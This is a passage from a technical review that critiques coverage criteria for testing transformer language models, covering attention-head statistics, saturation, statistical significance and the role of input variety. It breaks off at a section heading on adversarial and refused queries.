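| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.92 bits | (0.85, 0.15) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (−1, 0) | 1.52 bits | (−0.3, 0.5) |

A criterion that counts weights cannot distinguish the first row from the last, because the same weights combine different values in the two rows. Entropy also cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because it does not depend on which token receives the attention. Its maximum rises with sequence length, from 3 bits for eight tokens to 7 bits for 128.

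Output vectors don't distinguish the first two rows. That is harmless for this text, but it can matter for testing, because a model might take its information from the wrong word and still be right if that word happens to have a suitable value vector. Doing the same on another text could cause an error, and coverage of outputs would not have revealed the risk.

Queries and keys can change without affecting the attention weights. For instance, doubling every query and halving every key leaves their dot products the same. Values alone don't show how much of each value reaches the output.

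### How LeCov measures attention

Xie and colleagues use the output vectors. LeCov has nine criteria, and four of them concern attention. The other five concern neurons and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Let φₐ(*x*, *t*) be the output of head *a* at step *t* of the answer to prompt *x*. A statistic κ reduces this vector to one number. As in KMNC, the tester divides the range of κ for each head into *k* sections, *S*₁ to *S*ₖ, and counts those that the test suite reaches:

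$$\mathrm{Coverage}_\kappa(T)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big|\{\,i:\kappa(\varphi_a(x,t))\in S_i^a\text{ for some }x\in T\text{ and some }t\,\}\big|}{k\,|A|}$$

*A* is the set of heads. The four criteria use the mean (KMAC), variance (KVAC), kurtosis (KKAC) and skewness (KSAC) of the vector's entries. Skewness measures how lopsided their distribution is. The definition doesn't specify *k* or give a method for finding the bounds of the range.

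All four statistics ignore the order of the entries. The outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same mean, variance, kurtosis and skewness, but the next matrix can turn them into completely different updates. The statistics also depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary for head outputs. The vector (2, 0) has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has a mean of 1.41 and a variance of 0.

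It is also unclear what Xie and colleagues count as a head. They give the size of a head's output in LLaMA-7B as 4,096, but that is the combined size for all 32 heads in a layer, each of which outputs only 128 numbers. Either the figure is a mistake and the model has 1,024 units, or they computed the statistics once per layer and it has 32.

### LeCov's results

In the experiment with mutated TruthfulQA questions, the attention criteria also rose when the original questions came from more categories. The table compares suites based on one category with suites based on all of them:

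| Statistic | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (KMAC) | 8.0% → 9.4% | 7.1% → 14.4% | 7.1% → 14.2% |
| Variance (KVAC) | 6.5% → 8.9% | 7.5% → 24.9% | 5.8% → 13.0% |
| Kurtosis (KKAC) | 18.3% → 29.3% | 5.3% → 33.8% | 23.5% → 35.4% |
| Skewness (KSAC) | 9.2% → 19.1% | 3.6% → 9.5% | 10.3% → 21.2% |

Unlike the scores of LeCov's looser neuron criterion, these scores are far from saturated, partly because of the number of sections. If a head's values stay within the bounds, any text reaches at least one of its *k* sections, so coverage cannot fall below 1/*k*. A score of 3.6% therefore implies at least 28 sections, unless many values were out of bounds.

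The rise fits the idea that attention coverage responds to variety in subject matter. However, longer answers can also raise the scores, as they can for LeCov's neuron criteria, and Xie and colleagues do not compare answer lengths. On LLaMA2-13B, going from one category to two lowered KVAC from 7.5% to 7.1%, so small differences between suites mean little.

They then used the criteria to choose the tests most likely to fail. They ranked tests by coverage, took the top 5%, 10% and 15%, and compared them with a random selection and with three rankings based on the model's output probabilities (DeepGini, MaxP and Margin). The tests came from TruthfulQA, two other sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains text openings that a model may continue in a toxic way. One language model judged whether answers were truthful, and another judged toxicity.

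Xie and colleagues report an average error for each ranking, where lower is better. They count seven of the twelve pairs of model and dataset (three models, four datasets) in which an attention criterion had the lowest error. But LeCov has nine criteria and was compared with four baselines, so one of the nine would often come first by luck. A tester who had to pick one attention criterion in advance could not count on beating a random choice. On Vicuna with Natural Questions, the error is about 0.56 for random choice and between 0.56 and 0.59 for the four attention criteria. On Vicuna with RealToxicityPrompts, kurtosis does somewhat better than random choice, at about 0.80 against 0.84, but the other three attention criteria do worse.

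The third experiment used coverage to guide mutation. If a mutated prompt raised coverage, it went back into the queue to be mutated again. Averaged over the criteria and datasets, 76% of the tests triggered a defect on LLaMA2-7B and 49% on Vicuna. The baselines (random queueing and two versions of the attack algorithm AutoDAN) averaged 57% and 43%. A neuron criterion had the highest rate in six of the eight pairs of model and dataset, so attention criteria had the highest rate in at most two. The mutations included deleting and swapping random words, which can make a question meaningless, so some of the counted defects may not be real faults.

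### Other attention criteria are rare

MNCOVER is the only attention criterion that Guo and colleagues describe in their survey. Two criteria from 2026 use attention or the internals of language models, but neither counts heads. *RACC* (2026) extracts safety-related concepts from a model's internal representations and measures how many of these concepts, and combinations of them, a suite of harmful prompts triggers. Harmless prompts should not raise its score, whereas any new pattern raises the score of an attention criterion.

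Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, use attention to test programs that a language model has written. They split the programmer's prompt into requirements and ask a model whether a given test follows from the prompt. Then they artificially increase the attention on one requirement *R* and ask again. With *H* for the model's surprise at the answer "yes", the test *T* covers *R* if

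$$H(T\mid \text{prompt with more attention on } R)-H(T\mid \text{prompt})<\tau$$

where the threshold τ is zero or negative. In one of their examples, a function must average the integers from *n* to *m*, and must return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. Two ordinary tests can run every line of a program that omits the special case, but they leave that requirement uncovered. On two sets of programming tasks, tests guided by this criterion found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. This doesn't show that attention patterns reveal faults in the model itself. The method changes attention and measures the effect, and Tambon and colleagues consider single attention scores unreliable to interpret directly, since a transformer combines many heads over many layers.

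*Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) uses "coverage" in a different sense, to mean the attention that heads give to each part of a prompt. It uses this measure to choose which heads to switch off.

Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens. No published coverage criterion for these models seems to count heads or attention maps, although researchers use attention maps to study what individual heads contribute.

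### Removable heads

A head always attends to something, because softmax makes its weights sum to 1. With eight tokens, at least one weight in every row is 0.125 or more. The first text in a test suite therefore exercises every head, so a useful criterion must measure which states each head has been in. Reaching a new state tests a behaviour only if the state affects the output and the tester checks whether that output is right.

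Many attention heads have little effect on a model's average performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig switched off the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time, without retraining it. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed translation quality significantly when removed, and for four of those the quality improved. The researchers could remove about 20% of all the model's heads, and about 40% of a BERT model's heads, before performance dropped noticeably. But the effect depended on where the heads were. Leaving only one head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source text lowered the translation model's BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100, by more than 13 points.

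Voita and colleagues removed more heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) by training a model further with a penalty for using heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. Most of the heads that remained longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words. *Asymmetric Attention Heads* (2026) builds on this result, but gives heads different amounts of text to attend to instead of removing any.

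If a criterion gives every head equal weight, much of its score can therefore come from heads that rarely matter. Still, it would be a mistake to leave out every head that can be removed. Suppose two heads both detect negation, and the model works without either one but fails without both. Testing each head alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Average performance also hides rare cases. If a head decides one prediction in a thousand, removing it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That drop is easy to miss, but the affected case may be the one a tester is looking for.

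*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) gives examples of this dependence on the input. In one model, two heads in the first layer are very important for particular groups of images, and in later layers the importance of heads varies more from image to image. A tester could therefore weight each head by its importance for the current input rather than its average importance across a dataset.

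### Separators and first tokens

Clark and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that more than half of the attention in BERT-base's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token. They suspected that heads attend there when their function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradients supported this explanation because, from about the fifth layer on, small changes in attention to separators barely changed BERT's output. Kobayashi and colleagues added a reason in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The value vectors of separators tend to be short, so even a large weight adds little to the head's output.

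For weight bins, this means the largest weights often come from idle heads. If the attention weight on a separator moves from 0.85 to 0.95, it enters a new bin and raises coverage, with almost no effect on the prediction. Averages and variances of head outputs are less affected, because the output of an idle head is close to zero. Kurtosis and skewness can still be affected, because they do not depend on a vector's magnitude. For example, the outputs (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) have the same kurtosis. KKAC, which gave the highest scores in LeCov's suites with all categories, could therefore count variations in outputs that are too small to matter.

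Decoder-only models similarly concentrate attention on the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They ran Llama-2-13B on a long text, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose above 5,000 once the first tokens had dropped out. Perplexity was 5.4 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so their position mattered more than their content. An attention bin at the first position therefore mostly records that the model has a sink, regardless of the text.

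*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is, checked the results by intervening in the models, and found that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average. It would be better for a tester to record whether a head is active, and count its patterns only when it is, than to simply delete sink weights from the count. Deleting them would hide the head's move from idle to active, which may be the most interesting event in it.

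### Does attention explain predictions?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the assumption that a large attention weight means the model used a word. This assumption is part of why attention criteria seem natural. In the recurrent networks they studied, which had a single attention layer, attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

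Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that choosing new weights separately for each text proves little, because no trained model had produced them. They instead trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. They also gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. The original weights helped this network more, so training had put useful information into them. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention was hardly needed there.

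A tester using attention coverage only needs to know that a new attention pattern makes an untested fault more likely, not which word caused a prediction. Jain and Wallace's results leave this possible, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's don't establish it. Their dispute does show that a change in the attention weights may have no effect, as in the first two rows of the earlier example.

Conversely, a head can matter even if its attention pattern doesn't look relevant. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies heads that retrieve information from long texts. Earlier detectors picked out heads that attend to the same token that the model then writes. This method finds heads that copy text literally but misses heads that help build an answer from the meaning of a passage. A coverage criterion based on matching tokens would have the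 same gap.

A tester could deal with both errors by intervening on the heads. When a text puts a head into a new state, the tester replaces the head's output with that head's average output over earlier texts and runs the model again. The new state counts only if the replacement changes the prediction or shifts its probability by some minimum amount. For BERT-base, this takes up to 144 extra runs per text, one for each head, and it would still miss cases where two heads can compensate for each other.

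### Queries, keys and values

Ren and colleagues left queries, keys and values out of their count. They hope that including them would help future criteria detect signals related to errors and distinguish harmful changes to a text from harmless ones, but they did not test this. The three vectors would add 2,304 units per layer of BERT-base, or 27,648 in all, increasing their count by 43%.

The usual neuron criteria would not work well on these units. Adding 10 to every key bias in BERT changes all the key entries, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row of the attention table, which softmax ignores. The attention weights and predictions stay the same, while neuron coverage of the keys could rise to 100%. KMNC would avoid this problem, but it would still depend on the choice of axes, because multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose can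 change the individual entries while leaving every score unchanged.

Averaging over tokens, as Ren and colleagues do, would remove most of what keys can show. For example, if a head has a single query of 1 and two tokens with one-number keys of 3 and −3, the first token gets 99.8% of the attention. If both keys are 0, each token gets half. The average key is 0 in both cases. Attention depends on the differences between keys, so the tester has to compare tokens before pooling them. Scores for pairs of tokens make this comparison and don't depend on the choice of axes, but within one text they add little information beyond the attention weights.

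Value vectors are more promising because they contain information that the attention weights leave out. A tester could multiply each value vector by its attention weight and the head's part of the output projection, then measure the length of the result. Kobayashi and colleagues used this length to show that separators contribute little. It is small for sinks and does not depend on the head's internal axes. It also distinguishes the two patterns in the matrix example, unless the projection cancels the value vectors, because the third token contributes four times as much under the second pattern as under the first. No study seems to have used it as a coverage criterion yet.

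## Does coverage of a transformer respond to errors or only to new and varied inputs?

Adding erroneous inputs to a test suite usually raises its coverage, but the rise may occur because the suite has more inputs or because, in most experiments, the added inputs have been altered. Several early studies took the rise as a sign that coverage helps to find errors. Ren and colleagues separated these possible causes in transformers. Coverage rose almost as much when they added altered texts that the models still classified correctly, and it depended far more on how varied the texts were than on whether the models misclassified them.

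The study tested three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), two decoders (GPT-2 and Llama-2) and the encoder-decoder T5. The models were trained with five random seeds on four classification datasets: AG News (news topics), IMDB (film reviews), QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Two further datasets covered translation and summarisation. The seven coverage criteria were NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, NLC+ and CC, all computed from activations averaged over tokens. NC was run with three thresholds and KMNC with three numbers of bins, making 11 configurations in total.

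### Altered texts with and without errors

The original suite consists of 5,000 test texts that the model classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each class. Ren and colleagues make two larger suites by adding 5,000 altered copies to it. In one suite, the alterations leave the model's prediction unchanged, and in the other they flip it. In a pair of questions, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the prediction, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it. Three attack programs produce the texts with flipped predictions: DeepWordBug alters characters, TextFooler replaces words, and TextBugger does both. Both larger suites have 10,000 texts, so a difference between them cannot come from their size.

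The table shows how much coverage rose above that of the original suite. The first number in each cell is for harmless changes and the second for changes that cause errors.

| Criterion | Encoders | Decoders | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| KMNC, 100 bins | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
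| NBC | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| SNAC | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| CC | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

On the encoders, harmless changes increase NBC and SNAC 97% as much as errors do, and NC at the high threshold 92% as much. Over all configurations and architectures, Ren and colleagues report an average extra increase from errors of 0.28 percentage points in one passage and 0.32 in the abstract, but the values in their table average 0.23.

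Two differences are larger than an average in percentage points suggests. On the decoders, errors raise NC at a threshold of 0.75 by more than twice as much as harmless changes do. CC also rises more with errors on all three architectures, but it covers only 2 to 3% of the connections it counts, so a large relative difference amounts to few points. The smallest of these increases, 0.001, is rounded too heavily to give an exact ratio. Of the seven criteria, CC is the most likely to respond to something specific to errors, if any does.

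Even the small extra increase may come from the number of edits rather than from the errors. An attack program keeps changing a text until the prediction flips, so it may change more words than a harmless alteration, which has no such target. Ren and colleagues describe the two kinds of change as similar but do not report how many words or characters differ in each set. A text with four altered words would probably reach more new activation values than a text with one, whatever the model predicted. Pairing each error with a harmless version that has equally many changes would settle this. Ren and colleagues also count every flipped prediction as an error and do not report having human readers check that the altered text still means the same. If a replaced word changes the meaning, the new prediction may be right.

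Conversely, averaging over tokens could hide a real difference, because it dilutes changes at single tokens, including the classification token, which determines BERT's prediction. The experiment therefore shows that averaged activations barely distinguish errors from harmless changes, but not whether the maximum over tokens or the classification token would do better.

Ren and colleagues conclude that future criteria should amplify signals of error and suppress those of harmless changes. Kim and colleagues give a reason for caution. They created 101 faulty versions of an image classifier by injecting mistakes that developers typically make. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and the same images with adversarial perturbations that had not changed the original classifier's predictions exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that inputs a model handles correctly can help test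 its next version, and a criterion that ignored such inputs would overlook this use.

### Why a significant difference can be useless

Ren and colleagues used paired *t*-tests to check whether errors reliably raise coverage more than harmless changes do. They left out seven of the 33 combinations of configuration and architecture because coverage was already saturated. The *p*-value was below 0.05 in 16 of the remaining 26. For the encoders, it was 0.006 for NC at 0.75, 0.007 for NBC and 0.003 for SNAC.

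The test compares the average difference *d* with its standard error, which depends on the standard deviation *s* of the differences over the five runs:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{5}}$$

Suppose the extra increase in NBC averages 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then *t* is 4.5 and *p* is about 0.006. An average of 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.025 would give the same *t* and *p*. The *p*-value shows how consistent the difference is, but a tester who wants to find errors also needs the difference to be large.

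The average gap of half a point between errors and harmless changes on encoders is tiny compared with other influences on coverage, such as the choice of attack program. On BERT, adding errors from TextFooler brings NBC to 0.657, while adding errors from DeepWordBug brings it to 0.701, a difference about nine times as large as that gap. A tester who measures an NBC of 0.69 on an unfamiliar suite therefore can't infer whether it contains errors. The gap would probably be even smaller in a suite with only a few errors, because in this experiment either all or none of the 5,000 added texts are errors. It could matter more when coverage guides a long search for new tests, which Ren and colleagues examine in a separate experiment.

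Sixteen of the 26 comparisons have *p*-values below 0.05. If errors made no difference, only about one would by chance, so a small difference probably exists. But Ren and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests, and none of their results would pass the strictest common one (Bonferroni), which requires a *p*-value below 0.0019. Their smallest is 0.002. Four results also have the wrong sign. On T5, for instance, NBC rose by 0.199 with errors and 0.208 with harmless changes. A one-sided test for a larger increase with errors should then give a *p*-value above 0.5, but the published value is 0.064, so the averages and the tests may come from different runs.

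### What more ordinary texts would have done

The experiment has no third version in which the 5,000 added texts are fresh and unaltered. For the boundary criteria, a short calculation gives a rough idea of the result. Suppose a neuron's values on the test suite *T* and on the reference texts *R*, which set its range, come from the same distribution. The highest value of all is then equally likely to occur on any of the texts, so the chance that *T* exceeds the range is

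$$\frac{|T|}{|T|+|R|}$$

With equally many test and reference texts, SNAC should be about 50%, and so should NBC, because the same argument applies to the lowest value. On the original suite, Ren and colleagues measured 49.9% and 49.6% on BERT, 49.8% and 49.7% on T5, and about 45% on Llama-2. This suggests that they set the ranges with about 5,000 texts, a sample size they mention when discussing how to choose such data. If they had used all 120,000 training texts of AG News, the expected value would be 4%.

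Doubling the suite with fresh ordinary texts would raise the expected value from 50% to 67%, an increase of 0.167. The measured increases on the encoders were 0.193 and 0.194 with harmless changes and 0.198 and 0.201 with errors, so adding ordinary texts would produce most of the same rise. The alterations do have some effect of their own, since near-copies of texts already in the suite should otherwise add less than fresh texts. But a boundary coverage of 50% may only mean that the suite was as large as the reference set, so it doesn't show that the suite explored half of the model's unusual states.

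### Full coverage before any error is added

At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's NC on the original suite is already 1.000. BERT has 64,512 neurons in the count used here, so a score that rounds to 1.000 leaves at most 32 uncovered. Adding text, erroneous or not, therefore cannot raise the score noticeably.

BERT can reach nearly full coverage without a varied test suite. A suite of 2,500 texts from a single class reaches 0.999 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.997 at 0.5. Coverage also saturates in much smaller networks. In *DeepXplore* (2017), the complete test set for malicious PDF files brought neuron coverage to 100%.

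A stricter threshold or finer bins leave coverage more room to rise. On BERT, KMNC falls from 0.996 with ten bins to 0.930 with 100. This makes the criteria more sensitive to additional texts in general, but does little to help them distinguish errors from harmless changes. On the encoders, KMNC with 100 bins rises by 0.028 for harmless changes and by 0.029 for errors. Saturation therefore explains why some configurations show no increase, but not why the others hardly distinguish the two sets.

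### Errors that no attack produced

An attack program searches for texts that make a model fail, and these may differ from the texts the model gets wrong in ordinary use. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, tested coverage on ordinary mistakes. They trained a transformer 100 times to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, then ranked the test reviews by each coverage criterion, putting those that covered the most neurons or value ranges first.

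Weiss and Tonella scored each order of the reviews by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is high when misclassified reviews come early. A random order scores about 50%. The models misclassified about 16% of the reviews, so a perfect order would score about 92%. They also used a harder test set that added reviews with typing errors, wrong autocompletions and badly chosen synonyms.

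| Criterion used for sorting | Ordinary reviews | With corrupted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 26.5% | 30.8% |
| SNAC | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| KMNC, two bins | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| Distance-based surprise | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| DeepGini | 73.5% | 68.9% |

SNAC and KMNC do about as well as a random order, and NBC does somewhat better. NC does much worse because the models made fewer mistakes on reviews that activated many neurons. A plausible reason is that more neurons pass the threshold when the model is confident. Reversing an order turns an APFD of *a* into 1 − *a*, so putting the reviews with the fewest active neurons first would score 73.5% on ordinary reviews and 69.2% on the harder set, which is as good as DeepGini. NC does contain information about errors here, but a tester who puts high-coverage inputs first would tend to find the errors late.

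DeepGini needs only the model's output probabilities, not neuron activations. With two classes and a probability *p* for "positive", its score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it puts the reviews with *p* closest to 0.5 first. Sorting the reviews by their highest output probability, lowest first, is even simpler and gives the same order when there are only two classes.

Distance-based surprise compares a review's activations with those of the training data. It takes the distance from the review to the nearest training review of the same predicted class, and divides it by the distance from that training review to the nearest one of the other class. A high value means the review is unusual for its class, relative to the distance between the classes. Guo and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey, where surprise-based criteria rise with the number of errors a suite reveals and criteria based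 on single neurons' outputs do not. Newness can therefore help find errors if a criterion relates it to the boundary between the classes.

These results concern the order of single reviews, whereas Ren and colleagues score whole suites. A suite could have high coverage because its texts activate different neurons, even if each text activates only a few. Weiss and Tonella partly allow for this with a second method, which repeatedly picks the review that adds the most new coverage. The results for NC, NBC and SNAC are practically the same.

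Weiss and Tonella had already tested NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC on a transformer that classifies text, which contradicts Ren and colleagues' claim to be the first, to their knowledge, to examine traditional neuron coverage criteria on transformer-based language models. Sekhon and colleagues published their own transformer criterion in the same year as Weiss and Tonella's study, and LeCov followed in 2024. *RACC* credits Zhou and colleagues, also in 2024, with the first empirical study of existing criteria for safety tests of large language models. The newer parts of Ren and colleagues' work are the control with harmless changes and the comparison of NLC and CC across three kinds of transformer.

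### Many texts or many copies

For variety, Ren and colleagues adapted an experiment that Yuan and colleagues had designed for images in their paper on NLC, which in its later version has the title *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). They take a random tenth of the original suite and add slightly altered copies of these texts until the new suite again has 5,000. A larger version has several times as many copies of the same texts. They expect the original suite to have the highest coverage, the larger set of copies to come second, and the smaller set to come last. For NC at a threshold of 0.75, all three models have this order:

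| Model | Original suite | More copies | Fewer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.284 |
| BERT | 0.830 | 0.746 | 0.657 |
| T5 | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.672 |

Replacing most of the texts with near-copies lowered neuron coverage (NC) on BERT by 17 points. At the same threshold, NC for the encoders differed by 0.2 points between adding texts that caused errors and adding texts that did not.

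The paper reports the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of configuration and model for classification. By its own scores the number is 25, because it wrongly counts NLC+ on T5, where the larger set of copies scores 0.481 and the original suite 0.479. For translation and summarisation, the order holds in 18 of 22 cases. The paper gives the total as 44 of 56, but its tables contain 55 cases. A random order of three suites would match one time in six, so the agreement is far better than chance, even though the cases are not independent. Most of the exceptions come from saturated NC scores or from NLC and NLC+.

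The contrast is coarse, however, because a suite in which nine out of ten texts are near-copies is an extreme case that a tester would notice by reading a page of it. The comparison between the two sets of copies also tests size more than variety, since both start from the same texts. If the larger set contained the smaller one, its coverage could not be lower for any criterion except NLC and NLC+. It was lower in two cases, including KMNC with 50 bins on Llama-2 (0.868 for the larger set and 0.879 for the smaller), so the sets probably contain different copies. It is also unclear how many texts they start from, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500 but another passage mentions 100.

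Ren and colleagues also run a finer test on one configuration for each type of task. They keep the size of the suite fixed and gradually increase the number of different texts from which they make the copies. Coverage rises throughout. This is better evidence than the count of 44 cases because variety increases in steps while size stays the same.

Kim and colleagues dispute the expected order. They repeated the construction with images and compared the distributions of activation values in each suite using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A suite of noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by only 0.00006 on average. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was 0.0114, almost 200 times as large. By this measure, a small random selection can keep most of the variety of the full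 set. But the measure averages over many values, so it could miss the rare high activations that determine whether a neuron counts as covered. Their result shows that the order depends on how one defines variety, but it doesn't cast doubt on the drop in NC that Ren and colleagues measured.

### One class or two

In the third experiment, Ren and colleagues vary the classes in a suite by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. They call a balanced suite "fair" and expect coverage to rise from the first suite to the third. *DeepXplore* had already compared the neurons activated by inputs from the same class with those activated by inputs from different classes, and presented the result as support for neuron coverage.

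| Model (NC, threshold 0.75) | 2,500, one class | 5,000, one class | 2,500 from each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.339 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| BERT | 0.590 | 0.675 | 0.830 |
| T5 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.701 |

The expected order holds in 30 of 33 cases. The first step, doubling the number of texts, is of little interest because more texts of the same kind should raise almost any coverage score. The second step tests whether coverage responds to the kind of input, because it changes the classes but not the number of texts. On BERT, the second step raises neuron coverage (NC) by 15.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the first. It raises NC by only 2.4 points on Llama-2 and 2.8 on T5.

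Again the contrast is extreme, with one class either absent or making up half of the suite. A tester would more often want to know whether a suite with 80% positive reviews is too one-sided, but the experiment includes no intermediate proportions. Counting the model's predictions is also an easier way to measure class balance. The count is exact here because the model classifies every text in these suites correctly, and it would still be a good estimate for a reasonably accurate model that makes some errors. Coverage would add information only if it revealed differences within a class.

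In the published results, the two-class suite and the original suite have the same coverage to three decimal places in 29 of the 33 cases. That makes sense for IMDB and QQP, which have only two classes, because both suites then consist of 2,500 correctly classified texts from each class. But AG News has four classes and SNLI three, so their original suites should be more varied than the two-class ones. Perhaps Ren and colleagues used only the two-class datasets in this experiment, or reused the earlier values.

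### Why NLC falls when tests are added

In the experiment with errors, NLC fell on BERT, Llama-2 and T5 with all three attack programs. On BERT, it dropped from 0.193 to between 0.176 and 0.185. NLC fell because it measures how widely activations spread, and new texts can narrow the spread.

For a single neuron, NLC is simply the variance of its activations. Suppose *n* texts give activations with mean μ and variance σ², and a new text gives the activation *x*. The new variance is

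$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2+\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

The first term shrinks the old variance slightly, and the second adds something for the distance of the new value from the mean. The variance falls if the second term is too small to compensate, which is the case when

$$|x-\mu|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

(Ren and colleagues invert the fraction under the root, but this makes no practical difference with 5,000 texts.) In a large suite, adding a text whose activation is within about one standard deviation of the mean therefore lowers the variance. If the activations are normally distributed, this applies to 68% of ordinary new texts. The other 32% raise the variance by larger amounts, so ordinary texts leave it almost unchanged on average.

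Ren and colleagues explain the fall in NLC by the similarity of the altered texts to the originals. Similarity alone isn't enough, because adding an exact copy of every text would leave all variances and covariances as they were. When two sets of equal size are combined, the variance becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{both}}^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2}+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4}$$

If a neuron's activations have a variance of 1 on the original texts and 0.8 on the altered ones, and the two means differ by 0.2, the combined variance is 0.91. A neuron's variance therefore falls only if its activations vary less on the altered texts than on the originals and their mean doesn't shift much. Misspelled and replaced words may make the activations for different texts more alike, but the published values don't show whether this causes the fall.

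NLC+ avoids the fall by leaving out any text that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the texts. Order matters more for some datasets than for others. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images of several networks 20 times, the lowest score was 0.8 to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but at least 7.5% below it on the more complex ImageNet.

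The scores that Ren and colleagues publish for transformers show signs of the same instability. Adding the errors from DeepWordBug lowered NLC+ on BERT from 0.672 to 0.655. If the program had processed the original texts first and in the same order, NLC+ could not have fallen. On Llama-2, NLC+ is 0.660 for the original suite and 0.695 for the two-class suite, although the other ten scores are the same for both. If the two suites contain the same texts, the whole difference of 0.035 comes from their order. The increases in NLC+ that Ren and colleagues measured after adding errors were smaller, between 0.012 and 0.018. Averaging the score over many random orders would reduce the problem but require repeating the calculation for each order.

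### Measuring variety from the text alone

Because coverage responds mainly to variety, it needs to outperform measures of variety that take less computation. Ren and colleagues do not compare it with any measure based on the texts themselves, so their experiments can't show whether a tester gains anything by recording tens of thousands of activations per text.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) uses three such measures to choose tests that are likely to fail, and compares them with random selection. One compares the pairs of neighbouring units (2-grams) that occur in two texts. Another uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The third, normalized compression distance, needs only an ordinary compression program. With *C* for the length of a text after compression, the distance between texts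 *x* and *y* is

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If *y* is a near-copy of *x*, compressing both together takes hardly more space than compressing one, and the distance is close to 0. Unrelated texts have a distance close to 1. The measure is less precise for very short texts because the compression program adds some fixed overhead.

Any of the three measures would probably recognise the suites of near-copies. Counting different words could fail, because every new misspelling, such as "medicwne", would count as another word. A fair comparison would use suites that the three measures rate as equally varied and check whether the one with higher neuron coverage reveals more distinct faults. Ren and colleagues already have the texts and coverage scores needed to choose those suites, and the compression distance can be computed without running a model.

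## Which layers and tokens change coverage most?

In large decoder-only models, unusual queries raise neuron coverage most when testers measure it on attention outputs and at the last token of the query. Zhou and colleagues found this in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. However, attention outputs lead partly because of how they calculated coverage growth, and their experiment cannot show whether coverage rose because the models misbehaved or because the queries had an unusual form.

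### Ordinary, paraphrased, refused and adversarial queries

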